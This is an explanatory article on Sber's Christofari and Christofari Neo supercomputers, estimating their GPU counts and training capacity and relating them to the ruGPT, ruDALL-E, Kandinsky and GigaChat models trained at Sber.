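# Sber's Christofari supercomputers and the computing power behind GigaChat

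## The two supercomputers, 2019 to 2021, and what their speed means for AI

Christofari and Christofari Neo are two supercomputers that Sber, Russia's largest bank, built from Nvidia hardware to train artificial intelligence models. Sber announced the first in November 2019 and the second in November 2021. Both are named after Nikolai Christofari, the first customer of the savings bank from which Sber descends. Each machine is a set of servers connected by a fast network and working together on one problem. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel, perform almost all of the arithmetic.

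### Why a bank built them

The Russian state owns a majority stake in Sber, which was still called Sberbank in 2019. The bank was by then also trying to become a technology company, and bne IntelliNews' *Sberbank to create AI alliance, launches supercomputer* (2019) reported its plan for a "digital ecosystem" under the Sber brand. On the day the bank presented Christofari, chief executive Herman Gref also announced an AI alliance with the internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru, a mobile operator, an oil company and a state investment fund.

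Sberbank was already using the machine for speech recognition and automated customer service when it announced it. In a press release carried by Finextra, the bank listed further uses, including fraud detection, risk assessment and chatbots, and offered the machine to outside companies, government bodies and researchers.

SberCloud, a cloud company that Sberbank and the Russian IT integrator I-Teco had founded in 2018, rented out the machines (it later separated from Sber and became Cloud.ru). Promoting the service, David Rafalovsky, then the group's chief technology officer, argued that a small startup could hire the same capacity as a large corporation without buying hardware or employing specialists to maintain it. Because the bank shared both machines with paying customers, any estimate of what Sber could train depends on how it divided computing time between itself and those customers,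 which is not public.

### Christofari

Sberbank presented Christofari on 8 November 2019 at AI Journey, a conference in Moscow. The machine is built from Nvidia DGX-2 servers, each with 16 V100 GPUs and two 24-core Intel processors. *NVIDIA DGX-2*, published by the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, which runs a server of the same type, lists 32 gigabytes of memory on each GPU (512 in total), up to 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory, and a power draw of 10 kilowatts. Inside the server, Nvidia's switch chips let any two GPUs exchange 300 gigabytes a second. Between servers, data travels over InfiniBand, a network standard for supercomputers, at 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) a second per link. Because the links between servers are slower, engineers who split a large model over many GPUs try to keep the heaviest traffic inside one server.

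The machine fills one room of Sberbank's data centre at Skolkovo, a technology district in Moscow, and took less than a year to build. bne IntelliNews reported at the time that Sberbank had not disclosed the cost.

Customers got access to Christofari on 12 December 2019. According to East-West Digital News' *Sberbank and SberCloud launch Russia’s fastest supercomputer*, SberCloud's opening promotion offered 100 minutes of model training at the machine's full capacity for 100 roubles until the end of January. A year later SberCloud added ML Space, a platform that let customers prepare data and train models on Christofari without managing the servers.

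### Christofari Neo

Sber presented the second machine at the same conference on 11 November 2021. Neo consists of DGX A100 servers, the successor to the DGX-2. Each server has eight A100 GPUs and two 64-core AMD processors. Sber highlighted the 80 gigabytes of memory on each GPU in its release, which Financial IT published as *Sber Presents Its New Supercomputer, Christofari Neo* (2021).

The extra memory lets each GPU train a larger model. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model). These bytes store the parameter itself in two formats, the correction to it and some running averages. At that rate, a 32-gigabyte V100 can hold the training state of a model with 2 billion parameters and an 80-gigabyte A100 can hold that of a model with 5 billion, with no room left for intermediate results. Larger models have to be spread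 over several GPUs. The network was also faster, at up to 1,600 gigabits a second for each server.

Sber's own teams, SberDevices and Sber AI, had access first and moved the training of Russian-language models between Christofari and Christofari Neo. ICT.Moscow's *Sberbank Presents its Second Supercomputer Christofari Neo* (2021) reported that outside customers would get access through ML Space from 1 December 2021. Sber's release did not give Neo's price or location. Rafalovsky told Reuters that week only that the group was investing more than the year before and that capital was not a constraint.

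### How many GPUs

Sber's announcements left out the exact number of GPUs in either machine, but readers can work it out from TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers published every June and November. The list gives a number of "cores" for each system. For machines with GPUs, this number is the sum of the ordinary processors' cores and the GPUs' streaming multiprocessors, as The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) explains. A streaming multiprocessor is a block of arithmetic units inside a GPU. The V100 has 80 of them and the A100 has 108.

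A DGX-2 therefore counts as 48 + 16 × 80 = 1,328 cores. The November 2019 edition of TOP500 credits Christofari with 99,600:

99,600 ÷ 1,328 = 75 servers, or 1,200 V100s.

A DGX A100 counts as 128 + 8 × 108 = 992 cores, and the November 2021 edition of TOP500 credits Neo with 98,208:

98,208 ÷ 992 = 99 servers, or 792 A100s.

Both divisions give whole numbers, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the method were wrong. The method can also be checked against a machine of known size. insideHPC (2018) reported that Nvidia built a cluster from 36 DGX-2H servers, a faster version of the DGX-2 with the same number of cores. The formula predicts 36 × 1,328 = 47,808 cores, which matches the figure on the list.

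Sber's own numbers for Neo match. SberCloud said it had "more than 700" A100s, according to Data Center Dynamics. The bank published only a speed for Christofari, so we can only check that estimate indirectly. Microsoft Research had a DGX-2 cluster on the 2019 list, with 36 servers according to the formula. Its theoretical peak speed is 117 teraflops per server (a teraflops is 10^12 arithmetic operations a second). Dividing Christofari's peak by 75 also gives 117 teraflops.

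The results could still be slightly low. Yandex, the Russian search company, publishes the size of its own three A100 machines, and OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026) repeats the figures. The formula matches Yandex's figure of 136 servers for one machine, Galushkin, but gives 195 instead of 199 and 132 instead of 137 for the other two. Most likely Yandex ran the test with a few servers switched off or busy elsewhere. If Sber did the same, the true figures are higher than 1,200 and 792, but probably by no more than a few per cent.

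Based on these counts, Christofari has about 38 terabytes of GPU memory and Neo about 63. TOP500 lists no power figure for either, but an Emirati machine of 81 DGX-2 servers drew 673 kilowatts. Scaling that by server count would put Christofari at roughly 620 kilowatts.

### Why 6.67 and 11.95 petaflops understate the machines

TOP500 ranks systems by their speed on LINPACK, a test in which the machine solves one very large set of linear equations. Solving *n* equations takes about ⅔*n*³ operations, and the speed is that number divided by the running time. Rmax is the measured speed, and Rpeak is the hardware's theoretical maximum. One petaflops is 10^15 operations a second. Christofari reached 6.67 petaflops, 76% of its peak of 8.79, and Neo reached 11.95, 80% of its peak of 14.91.

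LINPACK requires 64-bit arithmetic, in which each number has about 16 significant digits. Engineers and physicists often need that precision because small rounding errors can grow over a long simulation. Neural networks mostly do not need it, because they are trained through many small, noisy corrections, and most of the multiplication can use 16-bit numbers, which have about three significant digits. Since 2017, Nvidia has built circuits for this called tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of 16-bit numbers at once and add up the results at higher precision.

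The difference in speed is large. IT4Innovations puts a DGX-2 at 130 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic and at 1,920 on the tensor cores, nearly 15 times as much. Nvidia's usual figures for a single GPU are 125 teraflops for the V100 and 312 for the A100, which gives these theoretical peaks:

- Christofari: 1,200 × 125 teraflops = 150 petaflops
- Christofari Neo: 792 × 312 teraflops = 247 petaflops

That is more than 20 times the LINPACK result in each case. (IT4Innovations' figure works out at 120 teraflops per V100 and would lower the first peak to 144, a difference too small to matter here.)

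A peak is a theoretical maximum, and the ratio is smaller when speeds are measured. HPL-MxP, a companion benchmark to LINPACK, lets a machine do most of the work at low precision. *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (Открытые системы, 2026) reported that on the November 2026 list the American system El Capitan scored 1.809 exaflops (thousands of petaflops) on LINPACK and 16.7 on HPL-MxP, about nine times as much. El Capitan uses different chips from the Christofari machines, so the factor does not transfer exactly, but it gives a fair idea of what a real workload gains.

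Advertised "AI petaflops", by contrast, can overstate a machine's speed in training. AnandTech's *AMD Scores First Top 10 Zen Supercomputer… at NVIDIA* cites Nvidia's rating of up to 700 AI petaflops for a cluster of 1,120 A100s, or 625 teraflops per GPU, which is double the figure above. The higher number assumes that half of the model's parameters are zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip, which is not the case in ordinary training. By the same convention, Neo would be rated at nearly 500 petaflops.

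### What each machine could train in a day

To turn speed into models, one needs the cost of a training run. The standard estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of a word in the training text. The six comes from counting. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. This takes two calculations of the same size as the first, one for the parameters and one for the signals passing between layers, and so adds four more. The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is minor unless the texts are very long. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only part of the network, only the parameters active for that token count.

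No training run keeps the GPUs at their theoretical speed. They wait for data from memory and from other servers, and some steps do not suit the tensor cores. The share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-tuned run on hardware of this age. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

- Christofari: 150 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 5 × 10^21 operations a day
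- Christofari Neo: 247 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 8.5 × 10^21 operations a day

At 40% utilization, the two machines sustain 60 and 99 petaflops. That is eight or nine times their LINPACK speeds, close to the ratio measured on El Capitan.

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of text requires 1.8 × 10^22 operations, which would take three and a half days on the whole of Christofari and a little over two on Neo. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. A run of that size would have taken two months on Christofari and about five weeks on Neo, with no other users on either machine.

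These durations are estimates, and each would double if utilisation were 20%. Of the two chips, the V100 is more likely to fall short of the assumed utilisation. It has less memory, so large models must be split across more chips. Its 16-bit format also covers a narrower range of values, so programmers have to rescale numbers during training to keep small ones from being rounded to zero.

Developers often report how much computing a model took in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. Christofari can provide 28,800 GPU-hours a day and Neo 19,008. But each of Neo's A100s does two and a half times as much work per hour as one of Christofari's V100s, so Neo does about 65% more work with a third fewer GPUs.

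### From 29th to 273rd

Christofari entered the TOP500 in November 2019 in 29th place, as the fastest machine in Russia. Neo entered two years later in 43rd place, behind three new Yandex machines, which made it fourth in Russia. Sber had introduced it a few days earlier as the country's new leader. Yandex's Chervonenkis came 19th with 21.53 petaflops, Galushkin 36th and Lyapunov 40th. The three are named after Soviet and Russian pioneers of computing and machine learning, according to East-West Digital News' *Yandex supercomputers top entries from Russia and Eastern Europe*.

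Yandex's supercomputers beat Neo mainly because they had more of the same chip. Chervonenkis has 1,592 A100s with 80 gigabytes each, twice as many as Neo, according to ICT.Moscow's *Chervonenkis* (2021). Neo performed better per GPU, reaching 80% of its peak speed on the test, compared with 73% for Chervonenkis and 64% for Lyapunov. Lyapunov beat Neo by 7%, but it used a third more GPUs in its test run, each an A100 version with half the memory.

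| Machine | GPUs | Rmax (petaflops) | Nov 2019 | Nov 2021 | June 2026 | Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | 1,592 A100 | 21.53 | – | 19 | 101 | 107 |
| Galushkin | 1,088 A100 | 16.02 | – | 36 | 134 | 140 |
| Lyapunov | 1,096 A100 | 12.81 | – | 40 | 161 | 172 |
| Christofari Neo | 792 A100 (derived) | 11.95 | – | 43 | 167 | 181 |
| Christofari | 1,200 V100 (derived) | 6.67 | 29 | 72 | 257 | 273 |

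The speeds in the table have not changed since the first entries, and the machines fall in the ranking because faster ones join the list. Neo ranked 50th in November 2022 (TOP500, 2022) and 167th in June 2026 (TOP500, 2026). Its latest drop came even though only 27 new systems joined the list, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). The leader, China's LineShine, is now 184 times as fast as Neo on LINPACK. Neither Sber machine is about to leave the list, since 2.85 petaflops was enough for last place in November 2025.

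Russia has only these five machines on the list, down from seven between 2021 and 2024, and none is newer than November 2021. Kazakhstan's two clusters, which use much more recent Nvidia chips, rank 110th and 128th, ahead of both of Sber's machines.

A rank also does not show that a machine is running. On 8 October 2026 a Ukrainian drone attack set fire to the Yandex data centre in Sasovo that housed Chervonenkis and Lyapunov and halted it, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Three days later the site in Vladimir that housed Galushkin stopped as well. Computing specialists cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought that fire and smoke had probably done serious damage to all three machines. Yandex denied this on 26 October, saying that the machines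 were unharmed and now in safer locations but not yet back online, as The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reported. Yandex is best placed to know, but it also has the most reason to reassure customers. Either way, Neo may have been the fastest Russian machine on the list that was running for some weeks that autumn. All three Yandex systems kept their places in November because TOP500 ranks machines by their test results, whether or not they are still running.

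### What the list leaves out

TOP500 is voluntary, and an owner has to take the machine away from its normal work, run LINPACK on it and send in the result. A company that trains AI models has little to gain from this, since LINPACK tests a different kind of arithmetic from the kind it needs, and competitors can learn from the result how much hardware it has. Открытые системы cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that five American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All 163 American systems on the November 2026 list, including those of government laboratories, make up 37.5% of its total performance. The two percentages measure different things, but a gap that wide suggests that much of the hardware used for AI never appears on the list.

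Some Russian supercomputers are also missing from TOP500. In October 2026, the security blogger Bitshield listed several in *Суперкомпьютеры России*: Moscow State University's MGU-270, which its owner rates at up to 400 "AI petaflops" without stating the precision; two clusters at the online retailer Ozon; and a new one at a large bank whose name is not public. The bank's cluster has a 64-bit peak above 11 petaflops with only 22 servers, which use Nvidia's later H100 GPUs, while Christofari has a peak of 8.79 with 75 servers. Nobody can rank the bank's cluster without a LINPACK result, but it would very probably place above Christofari, which was Russia's fastest machine in 2019.

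Sber's own entries end with Neo. They give the size of its two public supercomputers at the end of 2021 but don't cover any GPUs the bank has bought or rented since.

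## Models trained on the Christofari machines, 2020 to 2023

Between 2020 and 2023 Sber's developers published several text and image models, often stating how many GPUs each training run used and how many days it took. These figures give a partial picture of how the bank used its two supercomputers. GigaChat has since replaced the text models, and the image and video models that Kandinsky Lab described in *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) have replaced the early image generators.

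### ruGPT-3

ruGPT-3 is a family of Russian-language text models built to the design of OpenAI's GPT-3. Such a model learns to predict the next token from the tokens before it, and it writes by adding its prediction to the text and predicting again. Sber released the first versions in 2020 for a competition at AI Journey.

In a post on Habr, a Russian site for programmers, Sber's developers wrote that Christofari had 75 DGX-2 servers. The TOP500 core count gives the same number, so the total of 1,200 GPUs is well supported. The developers did not have all of these GPUs to themselves, because speech recognition, computer vision and other projects in the Sber group used part of the machine.

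According to an estimate in the same post, a single V100 would need about half a year to train the smallest GPT-3 design, with 125 million parameters, and Christofari would need "just a few hours". The second figure is roughly the first divided by 1,200. It assumes that no time is lost when the work is spread over many GPUs, a condition the developers called unattainable. In practice, their own model of that size took a week to train on 32 GPUs.

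Larger versions followed, up to ruGPT-3 XL with 1.3 billion parameters, which took about ten days to train on 256 GPUs. The team used Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed libraries to split the work.

The best evidence for the link to the machine is the project's README file, which Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, has copied. In it, the developers wrote that they did the pretraining (the main stage of training) on V100s in the "Christofari Cluster". That sentence is in the section on the Small, Medium and Large versions, so the link for XL is an inference, though a very safe one.

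The documents disagree about the amount of training data. The Habr post puts the first training collection at more than 600 gigabytes, about nine-tenths of it Russian. *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues, 2023) gives 450 gigabytes and states that the models were trained on 80 billion tokens in total. The README gives 80 billion tokens as the size of the dataset, which the models went through three or four times. The README is probably right, because 450 gigabytes of mostly Russian text contains roughly 80 billion tokens.

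Zmitrovich and colleagues also described ten other Russian models, most of them for analysing text or turning one text into another. The smallest took about a week to train on four V100s. The largest, FRED-T5-XL, took 45 days on 112 A100s. Training of the smaller FRED-T5-large started on 160 V100s and finished on 80 A100s, which fits Sber's 2021 announcement that its teams were moving Russian-language training between Christofari and Neo.

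### mGPT

mGPT applies the same design to 61 languages, including Tatar, Yakut, Buryat and other languages of Russia and its neighbours that had received little attention from developers. Shliazhko, Fenogenova and colleagues (2022), in *mGPT*, trained two versions on 600 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia and a cleaned collection of web pages. The version with 1.3 billion parameters took 14 days on 256 V100s. The version with 13 billion took 22 days on 512.

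The pair shows how much utilisation depends on a model's size. Both versions saw 400 billion tokens, so the larger one required ten times as many operations, yet it used only about three times as many GPU-days. By the standard estimate, the small model ran at 8% of the GPUs' theoretical speed and the large one at 26%. A likely reason is that a small model gives each GPU too little arithmetic to do between exchanges of data with the others. (The true percentages may be higher. The number of training steps, the batch size and the text length in the paper multiply to 629 billion tokens, not 400 billion, which would put the large model at 40%.)

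Shliazhko and colleagues also reported electricity use, which is unusual. The small model used 30,600 kilowatt-hours and the large one about 91,300. Dividing by the GPU-hours gives roughly 350 watts per GPU. A full DGX-2 can draw 625 watts per GPU, so the researchers probably counted only the GPUs, not the processors, switches and fans. They then added as much as 30% for cooling and other data-centre overheads.

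The paper does not name the machine. Most of its authors worked at SaluteDevices, the later name of SberDevices, and Christofari is the only Sber system on TOP500 with V100s.

### A worked example: the 13-billion-parameter ruGPT

Sber's developers, who publish as ai-forever, released the largest model in the Russian family as *ruGPT-3.5-13B* (2023) and used it to train the first GigaChat. According to ai-forever, the main training run for ruGPT-3.5-13B went through a 300-billion-token dataset three times and took around 45 days on 512 V100s.

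Three passes over 300 billion tokens make 900 billion, so the rule of six operations per parameter and token gives

6 × 13 × 10^9 × 900 × 10^9 ≈ 7.0 × 10^22 operations.

That is a little over a fifth of the computing that went into GPT-3. At 40% utilisation the whole of Christofari performs about 5.2 × 10^21 operations a day:

7.0 × 10^22 ÷ 5.2 × 10^21 ≈ 13.5 days.

The reported run used 512 × 45 = 23,040 GPU-days. On all 1,200 GPUs, this would take 19 days, about 40% longer than the estimate. A utilisation of 28% instead of 40% would explain the difference, and 28% is believable for V100s, given their small memory.

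The estimate assumes 300 billion tokens in each of the three passes, but ai-forever's description is ambiguous. It also gives the size of the training text as 300 gigabytes, which would hold only about 53 billion tokens at the ratio in the ruGPT-3 corpus. Three passes would then need 1.2 × 10^22 operations. Christofari could finish these in two and a half days at full speed, so the real run would have used 5% of the GPUs' speed. If 300 billion was instead the total over all three passes, Christofari would need four and a half days, and the real run would have used 9%.

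mGPT helps to decide between these readings, since its larger version had the same number of parameters and ran on the same number of V100s. At its pace, 45 days would be enough for about 820 billion tokens, or nearly 1,300 billion by the higher count. The figure of 900 billion falls between the two, and the others would mean that the same group of developers had become several times slower at a task it had already done. So 900 billion is the most likely total, and the figure in gigabytes is probably wrong or refers to something else, such as compressed files.

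The second stage added another 100 gigabytes of program code and legal documents and ran on 200 A100s for around 20 days. That is about 4,000 GPU-days, or five days on all of Neo.

### ruDALL-E

ruDALL-E, which Sber introduced in November 2021, generates pictures from Russian descriptions and follows the approach of OpenAI's first DALL-E. It treats a picture as a kind of text. One network converts images into sequences of codes from a fixed vocabulary, and a language model learns to continue a caption with the codes of a matching image. The codes are then turned back into pixels. Two further models choose the best of several results and enlarge it.

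Sber trained two versions on 120 million pairs of images and captions and named them after the painters Malevich and Kandinsky. In its model card, Sber AI's *ruDALL-E Malevich (XL)*, the company names Christofari and breaks down the work:

- Malevich, with 1.3 billion parameters, took 8 days on 128 V100s and 15 more on 192, or 3,904 GPU-days.
- Kandinsky, with 12 billion parameters, took 37 days on 512 V100s and 11 more on 128, or 20,352 GPU-days.

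The two training runs together used 24,256 GPU-days, or about 582,000 GPU-hours. Serokell's *How Sber Built ruDALL-E*, an interview with Sergei Markov, who ran SberDevices' experimental machine learning department, repeats the total. Sber AI called the training the largest computing task in Russia but did not compare it with other projects. With all of Christofari available, the two runs would have taken 20 days in total.

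### Kandinsky 2 and 3

The larger ruDALL-E model became Kandinsky 1.0 in June 2022. Five months later the team switched to diffusion, a method in which a network learns to remove noise from images. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the description. From version 2.1 on, the models worked on a compressed representation of the image and converted only the final result to full size, which takes much less arithmetic than working on every pixel.

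Kandinsky 2.1, from April 2023, added an image prior, a separate network that converts the numerical summary of the description into the summary that a matching image would have. This second summary then guides the diffusion. Razzhigaev, Shakhmatov and colleagues (2023) report in *Kandinsky* that the whole system has 3.3 billion parameters, of which they trained only about 2.2 billion in the main run. The rest belonged to networks taken from elsewhere or trained beforehand and left unchanged. The paper does not specify the hardware, so readers cannot estimate GPU-hours from it. Kandinsky Lab later wrote that version 2.0 was trained on a billion image-text pairs and version 2.1 on another 170 million.

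Kandinsky 3.0, released in November 2023, dropped the image prior. A much larger text encoder, which turns words into numbers, now fed the description directly to the diffusion network. Arkhipkin, Filatov and colleagues (2023) counted 11.9 billion parameters in *Kandinsky 3.0 Technical Report*, 8.6 billion of them in the encoder. They took the encoder from an existing language model, Flan-UL2, and did not train it further. The network they trained for this version had 3 billion parameters, so the total overstates the training work about fourfold.

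The team trained in five stages at rising resolution. The first three, up to 512 × 512 pixels, ran on 104 A100s, and the first used 1.1 billion image-text pairs. The last two, up to about a megapixel, ran on 416 A100s because larger images take more memory. Based on the batch sizes in the report, each GPU apparently handled 20 images at a time in the first stage and only one in the last. Arkhipkin and colleagues gave the number of training steps for every stage but not how long the stages took, so the GPU-hours are unknown.

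They did not name the machine either. Both GPU counts divide evenly into eight-GPU servers (13 and 52), which fits Neo but would fit almost any other A100 cluster. By 2023 Sber could have bought or rented A100s elsewhere, so the links to Neo are weaker than those to Christofari.

### How much of the machines the models needed

The table gives the evidence linking each model to a machine. "Technical" means the developers named the machine in a README or model card, and "publicity" means only a company announcement named it. "Inferred" links are based on the type and number of GPUs and on who trained the model. The shares are based on an assumed 1,200 GPUs in Christofari and 792 in Neo.

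| Model | GPUs and days | GPU-days | Machine | Largest share of its GPUs | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ruGPT-3 Small | 32 V100, 7 days | 224 | Christofari | 3% | Technical |
| ruGPT-3 Medium | 64 V100, 16 days | 1,024 | Christofari | 5% | Technical |
| ruGPT-3 Large | 128 V100, 16 days | 2,048 | Christofari | 11% | Technical |
| ruGPT-3 XL | 256 V100, 10 days | 2,560 | Christofari | 21% | Inferred |
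| ruDALL-E Malevich | 128–192 V100, 23 days | 3,904 | Christofari | 16% | Technical |
| ruDALL-E Kandinsky | 128–512 V100, 48 days | 20,352 | Christofari | 43% | Technical |
| mGPT 1.3B | 256 V100, 14 days | 3,584 | Christofari | 21% | Inferred |
| mGPT 13B | 512 V100, 22 days | 11,264 | Christofari | 43% | Inferred |
| FRED-T5-large, first stage | 160 V100, 35 days | 5,600 | Christofari | 13% | Inferred |
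| FRED-T5-large, second stage | 80 A100, 5 days | 400 | Neo | 10% | Inferred |
| FRED-T5-XL | 112 A100, 45 days | 5,040 | Neo | 14% | Inferred |
| ruGPT-3.5 13B, first stage | 512 V100, 45 days | 23,040 | Christofari | 43% | Inferred |
| ruGPT-3.5 13B, second stage | 200 A100, 20 days | 4,000 | Neo | 25% | Inferred |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | not in the paper | – | Neo | – | Inferred |
| Kandinsky 3.0 | 104, then 416 A100 | – | Neo | 53% | Inferred |
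| Russian-language models in general, 2021 | – | – | both | – | Publicity |

No run with a known GPU count used a whole machine. Most used a fifth of a machine or less, and the three largest V100 runs each used 512 GPUs, or 32 of Christofari's 75 servers. Only Kandinsky 3.0, if it ran on Neo, used more than half of a machine.

The V100 runs in the table add up to about 73,600 GPU-days, or two months of work for the whole of Christofari. Customers had access to the machine from December 2019, and ruGPT-3.5 came out in 2023, so these models account for roughly 5% of Christofari's capacity over those three or more years.

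The teams certainly used more computing power than the published figures show, because those figures cover mainly the final runs. Before training Kandinsky 3.0, Arkhipkin and colleagues ran about 500 experiments with different network designs. Shliazhko and colleagues trained five small versions of mGPT just to compare ways of splitting text into tokens. The figures also leave out failed and restarted runs, paying customers' work, and the speech and vision systems that competed with ruGPT-3 for the same GPUs.

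## The computing power behind GigaChat, 2023 to 2026

GigaChat is the name of both Sber's chatbot and the language models behind it. Sber launched it in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The bank's developers have disclosed less about its training than they did for their earlier models. They have mostly given parameter counts and sometimes the amount of training text, so outsiders have to estimate the computing power behind it.

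### From 13 billion parameters to 708 billion

The first GigaChat was a version of ruGPT-3.5-13B, trained further to hold conversations. Sber then moved to mixture-of-experts models. The GigaChat team's *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes the first of these, GigaChat-A3B, which has 20 billion parameters, 3.3 billion of them active for each token. The team trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, more than ten times the likely total for ruGPT-3.5-13B. (The paper also lists the run as "8k" steps of 16 million tokens, which would total only 0.13 trillion. The 8k is probably the length of each training text, 8,192 tokens.) The paper also includes the larger GigaChat 2 Pro and Max but doesn't give their size or training data.

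In November 2025 Sber published the weights of a far larger model, GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview. *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, the project's README from salute-developers, says the developers took inspiration from the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 but trained their own from scratch. Versions 3.1 and 3.5 followed in 2026, and Sber presented GigaChat 4 on 26 November.

| Model | Date | Total parameters (billion) | Active (billion) | Training tokens (trillion) | Context (tokens) | Training number format | Estimated operations |
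|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First GigaChat (ruGPT-3.5) | 2023 | 13 | 13 | 0.9 (likely) | – | – | 7 × 10^22 |
| GigaChat-A3B | 2025 (paper) | 20 | 3.3 | 10 | 131,000 | bfloat16 | 2 × 10^23 |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | Nov 2025 | 702 | 36 | 14 (weak source) | 131,000 | – | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 | 28 | 11 (press) | 262,144 | FP8 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| GigaChat 4 | Nov 2026 | 708 | 41 | 20 (press, target) | 1,048,576 | – | 4.9 × 10^24 |

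A model's context is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Bfloat16 stores numbers in 16 bits and FP8 in 8. FP8 halves the memory needed and roughly doubles the speed of arithmetic, but only on chips with circuits for it.

The token counts for the three largest models are less certain than the parameter counts. The model card for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, which is the same size as the preview, lists 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens (text written by other models) but no total. The figure of 14 trillion comes from *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, an entry in SourceForge's software directory. Drawing on Sber's technical report for GigaChat 4, Antipov (2026) wrote in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* that the developers had raised their target from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion. The lower number probably refers to GigaChat 3.5, since Antipov compares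 the new model with it throughout.

### How a mixture of experts saves arithmetic

A dense model uses all its parameters to process every token. Most of the parameters are in blocks, one per layer, that process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of these blocks with many smaller ones, called experts. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs. Layers often also have a shared expert that processes every token.

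GigaChat 4 has 256 experts in each such layer, and each token goes to eight of them and to one shared expert. If all the experts are the same size, a token uses 9 out of 257, or 3.5% of the expert parameters. The published totals then imply about 691 billion parameters in the experts and 17 billion in the rest of the network, which every token uses:

17 + 0.035 × 691 ≈ 41 billion active parameters.

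A dense model with 708 billion parameters would need 17 times as much arithmetic for the same text.

GigaChat-A3B has 2.4 times fewer active parameters than Meta's dense 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but the GigaChat team found that in practice their design only doubled the training speed. Routing takes time, and tokens are rarely spread evenly among the experts. In early experiments the router sent hardly any tokens to some experts and far too many to others. The team tuned a penalty for uneven loads and went back to an ordinary block in the first layer, where the problem was hard to fix.

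A mixture of experts doesn't save memory, because the GPUs have to hold every expert, including those a given token doesn't use. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of GigaChat 3 Ultra takes up 11.2 terabytes, which would fill 140 A100s. Neo has an estimated 792, so the model would fit in its memory, but that doesn't show that Neo is fast enough to train it.

### How linear attention makes long inputs cheaper

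Attention is the part of a language model that uses information from earlier tokens to process each new one. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it, turns the results into weights and takes a weighted average of the values. An input of *n* tokens requires about *n*²/2 comparisons in each layer. Going from GigaChat 3.5's context of 262,144 tokens to GigaChat 4's 1,048,576 would multiply the number of comparisons by 16. The model also has to keep the keys and values in memory, in a store called the KV cache, which grows with every token.

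Linear attention avoids both costs by leaving out the step that turns comparisons into weights. The output for token *t* is then simply the sum of (*q*ₜ · *k*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ over all tokens *i* up to *t*, and the order of the multiplications can change:

Σ (*q*ₜ · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ = (Σ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ) *q*ₜ

The expression in brackets on the right is a table of numbers whose size does not depend on the length of the text. The model adds *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ to it for each new token without going back to earlier ones. Four times as much text now takes four times as much work, and memory use stays constant. Sber's launch statement, published by CNews as *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026), describes this as keeping the context in compressed form and gradually adding to it.

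However, a table of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a million tokens. Sber's models use a variant called Gated DeltaNet, which manages the space better. It lets old contents fade, and before storing a new value under a key, it subtracts what the table already returns for that key. Sber also kept some layers that can look up individual tokens. According to *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026), the model has 48 linear layers and 16 that use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which selects the most relevant earlier tokens and runs full attention only on those.

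GigaChat 3.5 already combined linear layers with a more conventional kind. In the model card for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, the developers report that the KV cache is about four times smaller per token than in version 3.1, as expected if three-quarters of the layers no longer needed a cache, and that generation throughput is about 20% higher. The launch statement, in CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (2026), promised up to four times the speed on long texts. Both figures can be true because the saving grows with input length, but the 20% figure is a better guide to everyday use.

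This matters mainly for running the models. Most training uses much shorter texts, where attention accounts for little of the arithmetic, so linear attention hardly changes the estimates below.

### How long would Neo have needed?

With 36 billion active parameters and 14 trillion tokens, the training of GigaChat 3 Ultra comes to

6 × 36 × 10^9 × 14 × 10^12 ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 operations.

Neo can perform about 8.5 × 10^21 operations a day at 40% utilisation:

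3.0 × 10^24 ÷ 8.5 × 10^21 ≈ 350 days.

The next table shows how the answer changes with utilisation and the number of tokens, assuming the whole machine does nothing else.

| Model and tokens | Days on Neo at 50% | at 40% | at 30% | at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 Ultra, 14 trillion | 280 | 350 | 470 | 710 |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra, if only 11 trillion | 220 | 280 | 370 | 560 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, 11 trillion | 170 | 220 | 290 | 430 |
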